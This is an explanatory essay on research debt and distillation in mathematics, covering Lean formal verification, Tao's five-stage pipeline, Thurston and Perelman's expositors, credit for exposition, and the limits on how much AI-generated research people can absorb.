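# Research debt and distillation: the work of making research results understandable to people

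## What do "research debt" and "distillation" mean?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the software that checks such code, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Alpöge did not yet understand all of its arguments himself, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Partial accounts appeared within days, but Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported about ten days after the release that they had still not had a full independent human review.

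Research debt is the backlog of explanation still needed for results like this one and for far more ordinary ones. Chris Olah and Shan Carter took the idea from software in *Research Debt* (2017). Programmers call it technical debt when a shortcut makes a program quicker to write but harder to maintain. A researcher who publishes a theorem in the first form that works has taken a similar shortcut, and everyone who needs the theorem later has to work out the explanation that the researcher left out.

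Olah and Carter formally define research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Interpretive labour is the effort of getting an idea across, and the person explaining the idea shares that effort with the people trying to understand it. The term "interpretive labor" predates their essay, which cites a 2015 piece by Elizabeth Van Nostrand with that title. An author can spend weeks on an explanation that readers follow easily, or do the minimum and leave them to struggle. Every reader of a poor explanation has to make the extra effort, so the total effort grows with the size of the audience. It is nobody's fault that new ideas are rough, but the debt grows when researchers publish the rough version and move on.

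Debt in this sense can exist even when someone understands the idea well. Olah and Carter observe that individuals often have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, but keep it to themselves because no journal would publish it. When Alpöge's proof was released, nobody had a more developed version to share.

### Four forms of debt

The essay lists four forms of research debt. *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a reference page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, reproduces the list in full. The simplest form is poor exposition, which means that nobody has written a good account of an important idea. A doctoral student who needs one theorem may find it only in the original paper, whose author was writing for a handful of specialists and skipped every step they would know.

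Ideas can also remain undigested, even when their authors explain them as clearly as they can, because the analogies and ways of thinking that would make them easy do not exist yet. The history of set theory, as the mathematician Terence Tao recounts it in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), is an example. Mathematicians reasoned about sets and infinities for centuries without defining them precisely. Russell's paradox exposed a contradiction in their informal rules in 1901, and they did not reach a standard framework that people could inspect and teach until about 1930.

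The third form of research debt is bad abstractions and notation. Physicists count the electron's charge as negative, so an object that gains electrons becomes more negative, and every new student has to get used to this. Olah and Carter also side with the campaign to replace π with a single symbol for 2π, the measure of a full turn. In both cases, somebody made an early choice that the field never revisited.

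The last of the four forms is noise. There are too many papers to read, and a researcher who wants one sentence on what a paper found has to work through the paper to get it. Olah and Carter think experts experience research debt mainly as noise, and they partly blame institutions that reward people for being prolific. Poor exposition makes the noise worse because a badly explained paper takes longer to dismiss. Olah and Carter argue all of this from experience and don't measure how large any of the four forms is.

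### Distillation and its neighbours

Distillation removes research debt by reworking a known result so that people can understand it with less effort, whether through a better explanation, a better concept, a cleaner notation or a picture. The Alignment Forum page defines it more loosely as making a complex subject easier to understand, which would also cover a lecturer who explains the material patiently without changing it. Olah and Carter ask for more. They warn against treating explanation as polish, because a good explanation often transforms the idea, and they hold that this can take as much effort and insight as the discovery did.

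That requirement separates distillation from summary. A summary shortens a result and may save the reader from opening the paper, which helps with noise, but it leaves the concepts and notation unchanged. A distillation can easily be longer than the original because it adds the motivation and worked example that the paper lacked.

Popular science is written for different readers than distillation is. Techno-Science explains that, according to the Riemann Hypothesis, certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line. This tells a curious outsider what the hypothesis is about but doesn't give a number theorist anything to build on. Distillation is for people who want to use a result, or at least understand why it holds. For the same reason, Olah and Carter doubt that researchers can leave distillation to non-experts.

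Machine-learning engineers use "distillation" for something unrelated, training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. This produces a cheaper model but doesn't necessarily help anyone understand anything better.

### What a formal proof establishes

Checking whether a result is correct is another separate job, and in mathematics a computer can now do much of it. A journal proof is prose for experts that omits steps the author trusts readers to supply, and referees judge whether the gaps are harmless. In a formal proof, the author writes the argument as code under fixed rules of logic, and a program confirms that every step follows from the previous ones.

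Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning software for writing and checking such proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, and says that he uses it mainly for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. He adds that recent AI systems have made it practical for mathematicians to formalise their own papers. A very small Lean proof looks like this:

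`theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The text before `:=` names and states the theorem, that a + b equals b + a for any two natural numbers. The proof comes after the sign, and here it cites a fact already in Lean's library. A proof can be far longer than the statement it proves. The Riemann Hypothesis takes a single line to state in Mathlib, as the Spanish outlet Xataka notes in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, and Alpöge's proof of it took millions of lines.

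Lean checks proofs in two layers. A large outer program translates the author's shorthand into very elementary steps, and a small core, the kernel, verifies those steps one at a time. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. De Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, stresses that users can also export a proof and have other programs check it, which matters because Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, which helps because a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

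A successful check shows that the code proves the statement written in the code. Whether that is the theorem people care about is a further matter. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed tests for such claims on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and the Lean and Mathlib communities applied four criteria from it to Alpöge's code:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
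2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is logically valid, and does not slip through a flaw in Lean itself.

The third criterion can fail in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an AI system, some with Lean code attached. Of about 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Buzzard's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never said the code covered the papers' main results. Still, a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

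The code and the prose can also differ when both are sound. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the solution's Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that the two did not correspond. Hansen still believes that the code contains a real solution. Someone who studies the paper to understand the verified proof may therefore be studying a different argument.

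Even if all four criteria hold and the paper matches the code, the check doesn't show why the theorem is true. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's books balance without knowing the business. Lean (2026), the project behind the software, describes a similar case among people in a June 2026 presentation. Johan Commelin led a team that formalised a proof about which its own author, Peter Scholze, had lingering doubts. The team verified the proof with minor corrections, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it. Simplification is part of what distillers do, so checking a proof can help with distillation but does not complete it.

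### Tao's pipeline

Tao's essay, dated 18 August 2026 and based on a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, places checking and explaining in a longer sequence of five stages. He starts with the crudest goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it and still fail.

The first step is to generate a proof, but this alone produces many wrong solutions. Verification then establishes that a solution is correct without relying on its author's reputation or diligence. But even a verified proof may be understood by nobody, including the people who prompted the AI system. In August, three months before Alpöge released his proof, Tao called this a very real possibility for a major result.

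The third stage is a clear write-up that other mathematicians can read. Tao finds current AI systems uneven at this. Their grammar is nearly flawless, but they often dwell on trivial points and rush past the new idea, or leave out how the result relates to earlier work. He expects them to improve, but warns that over-polished text can be hard to learn from even when it is easy to read.

In the fourth stage, the community digests and accepts the result, turning an individual achievement into shared knowledge. Other mathematicians work through it and use it in their own research, and editors and referees, mostly volunteers, vouch for it. The last stage is canonicalisation, in which mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to neighbouring results and put it into textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most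 valuable stage. Many applications become feasible only after this stage, and AI systems learned their mathematics from its products.

Tao argues that the last two stages, acceptance and canonicalisation, are hard for authors and their tools to improve. Acceptance, he says, happens in other people. An author can help by describing the insights and the false starts, which AI systems do badly because they are opaque about how they reached a proof. Software can save referees time by screening out incoherent submissions, but neither authors nor software can accept a result on other people's behalf. If acceptance means acceptance by mathematicians, this is close to true by definition. The claim about canonicalisation is more open to doubt. Tao thinks tools will help least here because a field needs broad deliberation to settle on a definitive form, but an AI system could plausibly draft the more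 general theorem or the better proof. He may well be right, though he cites no failed attempts.

Of these stages, distillation covers the third and much of the work in the fourth and fifth. Research debt consists of results that have been verified but have not made it through the later stages. Tao predicts backlogs between all the stages if AI systems become reasonably good at research mathematics: proofs will arrive faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up, readable papers faster than referees can handle them, and published results faster than the community can put them into definitive form. He calls this "proof abundance". Mathematicians designed their journals, prizes and rules of priority for a long era of proof scarcity. The strain began before AI, as the literature grew, proofs became longer and more specialised, and referees became overworked.

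Tao would give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and canonicalisation. He also proposes a rule of thumb that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even after formal verification. A drawback of this rule is that a proof can be useful before anyone can explain it. For example, mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and any correct proof of the hypothesis would make those theorems unconditional.

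## Why does understanding take work beyond discovery, and why is that work scarce?

Olah and Carter's claim that a good explanation can take as much insight as the discovery itself is a strong one. The case for it has four steps:

1. A first proof records the route its author happened to find, which is rarely the shortest or the clearest.
2. Explaining a result well usually means changing it, by choosing new definitions or rebuilding the argument around a different idea.
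3. Making those changes takes skill comparable to the skill of discovery.
4. People with that skill earn more credit by discovering things, so few of them spend their time explaining.

The geometer William Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, gives reasons to believe the first two. He observes that one specialist can often explain the solution of an important problem to another in a few minutes. The same proof takes an hour to present as a talk and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. People draw, gesture and interrupt each other in conversation, but a writer translates ideas into symbols that every reader has to translate back.

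A complete and correct paper can therefore leave out what the reader most needs. Thurston's example is the derivative. It has a precise logical definition, but mathematicians also picture it as the slope of a tangent line, or as what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. The differences between these pictures start to disappear once someone writes them out as formal definitions. Thurston also shows how a well-chosen concept can shorten an explanation. Before mathematicians had the word "manifold" for a space that looks like ordinary flat space close up, an author had to describe local coordinates and state that at least one of ten determinants was not zero. Thurston is unsure whether such names gave experts new insight, but they made existing insights much easier to pass on.

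### Thurston's two fields

Thurston first worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a closed book. He quickly proved several major theorems about them, including one that determines which manifolds have a foliation. The American Mathematical Society gave him its Veblen Prize for this work in 1976 (*W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, 2019). By his own account, other mathematicians then left the field. Within a couple of years they were advising each other to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying the subject. He was sure that plenty of good problems remained.

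He blames his writing and a mistake about what his colleagues wanted. His papers relied on background that the young field had never standardised, and they included remarks that most readers found mysterious, such as that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". His colleagues wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems to prove under their own names, but he had assumed they wanted answers.

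Thurston worked differently when he turned to three-dimensional manifolds. He conjectured that all of them break up into pieces that each carry a standard geometry (the geometrization conjecture), and two or three years later he proved it for a large class called Haken manifolds. The proof drew on hyperbolic geometry, which most topologists then regarded as an arcane side branch. At a 1980 workshop at Bowdoin College, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to prepare the analysts for them. Other parts were quick for analysts and slow for topologists, and some would have taken more than an hour to explain to anyone in the room.

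So he put most of his effort into the background. He mailed course notes every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people, and explained the full details only to the few who were ready for them. Seminars worked through the notes, and participants often wrote back that the notes were beautiful but that one section had taken them three weeks. When he published substantive parts of the proof, he got almost no feedback. He concluded that mathematicians had wanted his ways of thinking more than his proof, and that publishing theorems slowly had left others room to earn credit. The subject flourished, and others found new proofs of his theorem.

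On geometrization, however, Thurston both explained more and claimed fewer results for himself, so we can't tell from his experience whether clearer papers alone would have kept people working on foliations. If they left mainly because he was proving all the theorems himself, better exposition might have made little difference.

Thurston also had a stake in the story, because he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his geometrization work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this context. It also states that the proof never appeared in full, while Thurston maintained that published sources by him and others documented it. Jaffe and Quinn answered him in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994). They agreed that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians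 communicate, but thought he had moved away from "truth in advertising" about what an author has proved, and from the goal of getting proofs into the written record.

### Perelman's papers and their expositors

Thurston expected that a proof of the full geometrization conjecture would probably not be an extension of his own, and Grigori Perelman did use a different method. He posted *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications* in November 2002, *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds* in March 2003 and a short third paper that July. The three papers total about 70 pages and also settled the Poincaré conjecture of 1904, a special case of Thurston's. The Poincaré conjecture is that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space with no edge can shrink to a point, the space is a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending.

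Perelman was completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun in 1982 with the equation

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g gives the distances in the space and Ric(g) is a measure of its curvature. The equation changes the distances over time so that the curvature tends to even out, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. But a thin neck in the space can pinch shut before the rest has become round. Hamilton's remedy, called surgery, was to cut out the neck, cap the two ends and continue the flow. Making this work required describing the pinching regions and proving that infinitely many surgeries can't occur in a finite time. Perelman supplied the ideas for both. He also argued that if every loop in the original space can be shrunk to a point, the whole space eventually vanishes under the flow. Working backwards through the surgeries then shows that the original space is a sphere.

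Three pairs of mathematicians wrote out Perelman's arguments at length. Kleiner and Lott began *Notes on Perelman's papers* within months of the papers' release. Cao and Zhu's *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture* (2006) covers both conjectures, while Morgan and Tian's *Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture* concentrates on the first.

| Exposition | First public version | Length |
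|---|---|---|
| Kleiner and Lott | June 2003 for the first paper, September 2004 for the first two | 269 journal pages (2008) |
| Cao and Zhu | June 2006 | 328 journal pages |
| Morgan and Tian | July 2006 | 486 manuscript pages before the bibliography (book, 2007) |

Each account is roughly four to seven times as long as Perelman's three papers combined. Much of the extra length consists of steps he left out. Kleiner and Lott call his proofs "concise and, at times, sketchy". They marked several incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but found that Perelman's own methods could repair all of them.

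Cao and Zhu describe some gaps that took research to fill. One of Hamilton's theorems lets a geometer take the limit of a sequence of flows, but it applies only to smooth flows, and surgery interrupts the smoothness. Perelman's idea was to arrange the surgeries to happen far from the region under study. Cao and Zhu, building on work by Zhu and Bing-Long Chen, added a proof that the flow in that region also stays smooth for a short but guaranteed time. Without this proof, they write, nobody could be certain that Hamilton's theorem applied. Perelman had also announced a result about thin, collapsing regions, but its proof was still unavailable in 2006, so Cao and Zhu used a published theorem by Shioya and Yamaguchi instead.

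Morgan and Tian wrote at length for a different reason. Earlier claimed proofs of the Poincaré conjecture had turned out to be wrong, and Morgan and Tian wanted their account to convince people and be accessible to a wider audience. They warn that experts may find some points explained in too much detail.

Perelman's proof is good evidence that a terse proof can leave specialists with years of work. It is weaker evidence that explaining an idea transforms it, because Kleiner and Lott deliberately avoided reorganising the argument and kept Perelman's section numbers so that people could read the two texts side by side. Their freest explanation is an overview that goes through the proof three times, from a crude sketch to detailed commentary. The case also does not show that explaining the proof was as hard as finding it, since the Poincaré conjecture had been open for almost a century and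 three teams wrote out the solution within four years.

Those three teams produced more than a thousand pages, but most theorems don't attract the attention or money that the Poincaré conjecture did. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The institute also supported Kleiner and Lott's notes on the second paper and published Morgan and Tian's book.

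Even here, the expositors' share of the credit caused conflict. A 2006 survey, *Structures of Three-Manifolds*, called Cao and Zhu's article the first complete account and described Kleiner and Lott's newer notes as apparently sketchy at several important points. Kleiner and Lott complained that Cao and Zhu had not properly attributed their work. Cao and Zhu apologised, published an erratum and changed their article's title and abstract to reflect their view that Hamilton and Perelman deserved full credit for the proof.

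### Credit for explaining

The English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in his memoir *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that "exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." He thought the scorn that "the men who make" feel for "the men who explain" was largely justified. David Bessis, who proved a well-known conjecture before leaving academia, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that mathematicians still live under "Hardy's curse". He describes an unwritten code under which mathematicians get no credit for definitions, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems.

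Bessis dislikes the code of judging careers by theorems, but he explains why it lasted so long. A proof is either right or wrong, so the code left less room for favouritism. Theorems were also a rough measure of conceptual progress, because a person could rarely solve a hard problem without inventing a new way of thinking about it.

Bessis's own career illustrates how hard it is to build concepts and how little the work is rewarded. He considers his best work to be two definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. Once he had them, the theorem he ranks as his second-best work took only a few more pages, and one of the definitions later helped him prove the conjecture he is best known for proving. Other mathematicians worked the new language into a 700-page book. This fits the claim that finding the right concepts can be as hard as proving the theorem, but Bessis was doing original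 research, not explaining someone else's result.

He never wrote up what he regards as his best theorem. He announced it on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would supply the proof, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's reason to prove it. This partly supports Jaffe and Quinn's insistence on written proofs, since an author who announces a result without writing up the proof can leave work that nobody else will get credit for finishing.

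AI systems can now leave cleanup work for others on a much larger scale. The start-up Math Inc produced a Lean proof, about 200,000 lines long, of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It overtook a project that the Mathlib community had been working on for years. The proof was correct, but it lacked the general definitions and reusable parts that would let other people build on it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whom Bessis quotes, calls adding them "extremely difficult and time-consuming". Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first, and Bessis sees no social reward left for anyone who cleans up the code.

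Bessis relies on his own experience and colleagues' remarks, and doesn't measure how widespread the attitude is. A mathematics professor commented under the essay that the mathematicians they deal with don't seem to hold it. Even someone who enjoys explaining and has sympathetic colleagues needs a salary.

The history of *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal that Olah and others founded to publish explanations, suggests that people can't sustain this work on goodwill alone. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, attributes the journal's closure in 2021 largely to burnout. Each article needed a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a web developer. Academics had little time for work that would not advance their careers, and measures such as the h-index, which scores researchers by citations to their publications, were not designed for interactive articles.

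In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) divides the work that follows a discovery into two parts. The easier part is establishing that a proof is correct, which machines can now take on. The harder part is reading the proof, repairing it, relating it to other work and teaching it, which can take years and which he finds nobody pays for directly. Perelman's expositors had to do both parts together, because nobody could be sure of his proof until somebody had written out the missing steps. Checking a proof in Lean removes that reason for writing a long exposition, so mathematicians could end up writing fewer explanations even if they came to respect expositors as much as discoverers.

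### Results as black boxes

A result can be useful to people who don't understand why it holds. Thurston acknowledged that people sometimes want a validated theorem only "so that they can quote it and rely on it". Mathematicians quickly began to rely on his theorem about Haken manifolds, partly because they trusted him and the experts he had talked to. Formal proof makes relying on a theorem without understanding its proof safer than it was in his day, provided the formal statement means what people think it means.

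Bessis emphasizes understanding, but he would accept a black box when the application matters enough. He thinks it would be rational to spend ten billion dollars computing a solution to the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power closer, even if nobody could understand the solution for another century or two. He would not say the same of the Riemann Hypothesis, because he sees understanding as the purpose of pure mathematics, while a fusion engineer mainly needs a design that works.

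The objection is stronger in medicine. If an AI system found a cure that nobody could explain, waiting for an explanation would cost lives. Heidari and Mohseni's main argument in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) is that science should aim at lasting human understanding, but they agree that doctors should use a treatment once clinical trials show that it works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still use lithium without fully understanding it. The explanation can come later, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent on it can't be spent on finding the next treatment.

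In an emergency, Heidari and Mohseni would go further and let researchers hand the investigation and its interpretation entirely to AI, on four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose what they have done, and the results must get priority for later explanation. A democratic decision seems unlikely to come quickly enough in an emergency, and the paper doesn't describe a procedure for making one.

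A philosophical form of the objection is that scientists have always depended on things they don't understand. Few physicists, for example, can derive every result behind their instruments. Heidari and Mohseni reply that someone else usually does understand, and colleagues can question that person. When no human understands an AI system's result, there is nobody to ask. Having someone to ask matters most when something goes wrong or when somebody wants to adapt the method to a new problem. It matters much less to someone who only needs to quote a computer-checked theorem.

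### "Potential" progress

Heidari and Mohseni want the scientific record to show which results people understand. They call a finding verified when researchers have checked it by accepted methods, such as replication or formal proof. They call it understood when members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and challenge it. Until then, they count it as only "potential" progress.

The term depends on a disputed account of what progress is. Some philosophers hold that science advances whenever it accumulates knowledge, and for them a correct but unexplained theorem is already progress. Heidari and Mohseni side with the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, who holds that science advances when people understand more. Their practical proposals are useful on either account:

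- **Labelling:** a paper that reports an AI-found result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence:** a later argument that relies on an unexplained result says so.
- **Funding and credit:** funders pay for the work of explaining verified results, and institutions count it as research.
- **Priority:** explainers start with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results on which many others depend, and results that bear on what society should pursue.

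Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which came out the month after this paper, shows how the rules would work. The many theorems that assume the hypothesis would all have to carry a dependence note, and because there are so many, the proof would be near the top of the queue for explanation. But the label is a yes-or-no statement, so it can't record Alpöge's partial understanding of his own proof. Heidari and Mohseni themselves say that understanding comes in degrees. They expect reviewers to catch false claims by asking authors to explain their results, which would add to the work of referees who are already short of time.

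Labels would show where explanations are missing, but somebody would still have to write the explanations. The economist Filipe Campante, in a guest post on the blog *Programmable Mutter*, expects AI to make people who can do this more valuable. He draws on an experiment that he and his co-authors ran with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. They asked one group of readers to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, while a control group saw only real photographs and no mention of AI. The first group trusted the news less afterward, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet they visited the paper's site more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions, because a fairly reliable source is worth more when reliability is scarce. Campante expects the same to happen with experts who can follow what an AI system has done. He adds that even when a result simply works, people will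 need experts to run the tests that show it does.

But the experiment is about telling true from false, and Lean already does much of that for mathematical proofs. The experiment therefore gives less reason to expect demand for people who can explain why a theorem is true. Newspaper readers also pay for the service they value, while mathematicians who write good explanations usually give them away. There are some signs of a paying market. Collas passes on reports that AI companies got disappointing results from training on published mathematics and had to commission new texts from mathematicians. The companies were buying explanations to train their models, and Collas does not say whether other mathematicians will ever get to read them.

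## When writing costs almost nothing, what limits how much people absorb?

If AI systems wrote the explanations that researchers have no time to write, the shortage of explainers would matter much less. People would still need time to understand those explanations, and a researcher has only so many hours for that. Olah and Carter put the relationship into a formula in *Research Debt*. An author spends an effort a on explaining a result, and each of N readers spends an effort b on understanding it, so the total is

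a + bN

Every new reader has to spend time understanding an explanation, so small savings per reader can add up. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so an explanation that saves each of them one second saves about 28 hours in total.

The formula also shows when extra work on an explanation is worth it. Suppose an author spends 40 more hours on a paper, and this saves each reader half an hour. The extra work breaks even at 80 readers. With 1,000 readers, it saves 500 hours in total, but if only 20 people ever study the paper, it saves 10. Some research debt is therefore sensible, even in a field that gives explainers full credit.

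AI changes this calculation most for results with few readers. If writing takes no time, any time an explanation saves readers is a gain, so a paper with 20 readers can have as good an explanation as one with 1,000. The calculation changes much less for widely read results. Suppose an author spends 200 hours explaining a result, and each of 1,000 readers takes ten hours to understand it. Eliminating the writing time saves 200 of the 10,200 total hours, about 2%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to research, where speeding up one step moves the bottleneck to a later one.

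Writing takes some resources, even for AI systems. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on whole research fields. An agent here is a language model that can use tools and work through many steps without supervision. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave the agents no scientific ideas and told them to keep making progress. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers, mostly in optimisation theory, and proposals for 8 programmes of laboratory experiments.

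The researchers roughly estimated that turning a set of results into a paper used more computation than finding the results, partly because five new AI reviewers went over every stage of a draft. The researchers' subscriptions limited their computation, so every paper they asked for left less for new results. Fourteen of the 45 potential papers exist only as notes, so AI agents can evidently build up research debt too. At pay-per-use prices, though, the agents' work in the first four weeks, including the research, would have cost only a little over $15,000, or about $9 for each page of the drafts.

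### The reading budget

If each of N researchers in a field spends a hours a year explaining one result and b hours studying each colleague's result, the field spends N(a + b(N − 1)) hours in total, which grows roughly with the square of its size. A researcher who has 500 hours a year for reading and needs ten hours per result can follow 50 colleagues. Following everyone in a field of 500 would take 4,990 hours, more than two years of full-time work. Olah and Carter argue that people respond by specialising, and that how far they must specialise depends on how well they explain their work to each other. If better explanations cut the time per result to five hours, the same researcher could follow 100 colleagues.

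AI also changes how many results each researcher produces, so it helps to count results instead of people. Suppose a person or a community has H hours a week for new results, each result takes t hours to understand, and r new results appear each week. Understanding all of them would take r × t hours, so

share absorbed ≤ H / (r × t)

with a maximum of 1. This is an upper limit because people also lose time to false starts and to papers that turn out to be useless. The table applies it to a research group that has 40 hours a week for reading and faces a tenfold rise in results.

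| Situation | Reading hours a week | Hours per result | New results a week | Share absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 40 | 8 | 5 | 100% |
| Ten times as many results | 40 | 8 | 50 | 10% |
| Results also take a tenth of the time to understand | 40 | 0.8 | 50 | 100% |
| The group also has ten times as many readers | 400 | 8 | 50 | 100% |
| The group studies only one result in ten | 40 | 8 | 50 | 10%, but chosen by the group |

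The group can combine these remedies, for example by halving the time per result and recruiting five times as many readers. But extra readers help only if they divide up the results. Each member then understands a tenth of the new work and has to learn about the rest from colleagues, who need time to explain it. If every member needs to understand the same result, a larger group just spends more hours on it.

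Choosing what to study also takes time. If the group needs 15 minutes to decide whether a result deserves study, sorting 50 results takes 12.5 hours. That leaves 27.5 hours, enough to study three of them properly and start a fourth. At 160 results a week, sorting would fill all 40 hours, leaving none for study. An AI system could do the sorting, but the group would depend on its judgement of what matters.

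The time needed to assess a result also depends on the reader and the result. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) warn in *Managing Verification Debt* that length is a poor guide to this time, since a brief AI answer can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. They add that a novice may need days to judge a claim that an expert can judge in minutes. A group that recruits readers from outside its field therefore gains reading hours but also needs more of them per result.

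In mathematics, r appears to be rising quickly. The share of new mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv that disclosed a substantial contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% by 20 August, according to *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026). This figure doesn't show how many extra papers people wrote, and some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI. OpenAI's October release is easier to count. If each of its 722 papers took three working days to study, one person would need more than eight years to study them all. Even reading a 500-word summary of every paper would take about 25 hours in total.

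### Reading words and working through ideas

People can't reduce t much by reading faster. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. Psychologists had long quoted 300 as the normal speed, partly because some tests used very short or very easy texts.

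A rough calculation that Brysbaert takes from the psychologist Mark Seidenberg shows why the figure isn't much higher. Readers see about seven letters clearly each time their eyes rest on a line, and their eyes rest about four times a second. This comes to 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words if a word and the space after it take up six characters. Brysbaert also cites a review that concluded nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

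At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 29 pages of 500 words in an hour. The 166-page manuscript behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result would take about six hours. Ronald Carver estimated that people slow down to 200 words a minute when they read to learn and to 138 when they memorise. Brysbaert found no evidence for separate speeds, apart from the difference between reading and scanning. Even at 138 words a minute, the manuscript would take only ten hours, but Celik and Al-Hashimi report that mathematicians were still digesting it a month after its release.

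The mathematicians had other things to do during the month, so it represents less than a month of work. Thurston's estimate of hours or days for a paper of 15 or 20 pages is a better comparison, since reading the words alone would take 30 to 40 minutes.

The agents wrote up 35 of their 53 projects, in 1,699 pages. At Brysbaert's average speed and 500 words a page, one person could read them in about 60 hours, or seven and a half working days. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that checking each project for correctness, novelty and usefulness takes three working days, which makes 105 days for those 35 projects and about 160 for all 53. On these figures, reading the 35 write-ups is only about 7% of the work of checking them. The three days are a guess, and they think the true figure is probably higher. They found that in the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two of them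 could read in a week.

Their guess also gives a rough value for the reading budget. Fifty-three projects in four weeks is about 13 a week. At three days of study each, those would take roughly 320 hours a week. If both researchers stopped all other work and each read for 40 hours a week, they would get through a quarter of the projects. The agents could have produced more, because they spent most of those weeks waiting for their usage limits to reset.

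Software that checks formal proofs could reduce t by doing some of the three days' work. But people would still need time to confirm that the formal statement is the right one and to learn from the proof, which Gusev and Bernal Neira treat as separate from reviewing it.

Cosme Llópez supervised a bachelor's thesis that was a formalisation in Lean. AI agents then formalised all of its content again over a couple of nights, along with part of a paper by Cosme Llópez. When he and the student wrote about this, they had not yet audited the code in detail. They argue that formalisation is becoming easier much faster than understanding what someone has proved and why it matters is.

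### Where the saved time goes

AI also saves researchers time on other tasks, and in principle they could spend that time reading. More than 600 scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science* reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. If they spent all of it on papers that take three working days each, they could study about 15 more papers a year. But they said they mostly put the time into more research, which increases r instead of H.

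Gusev and Bernal Neira report from the same survey that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI use more than a quarter of that time to check its output. The other 54% keep at least three quarters of the time they save, so checking reduces the benefit for scientists but doesn't cancel it.

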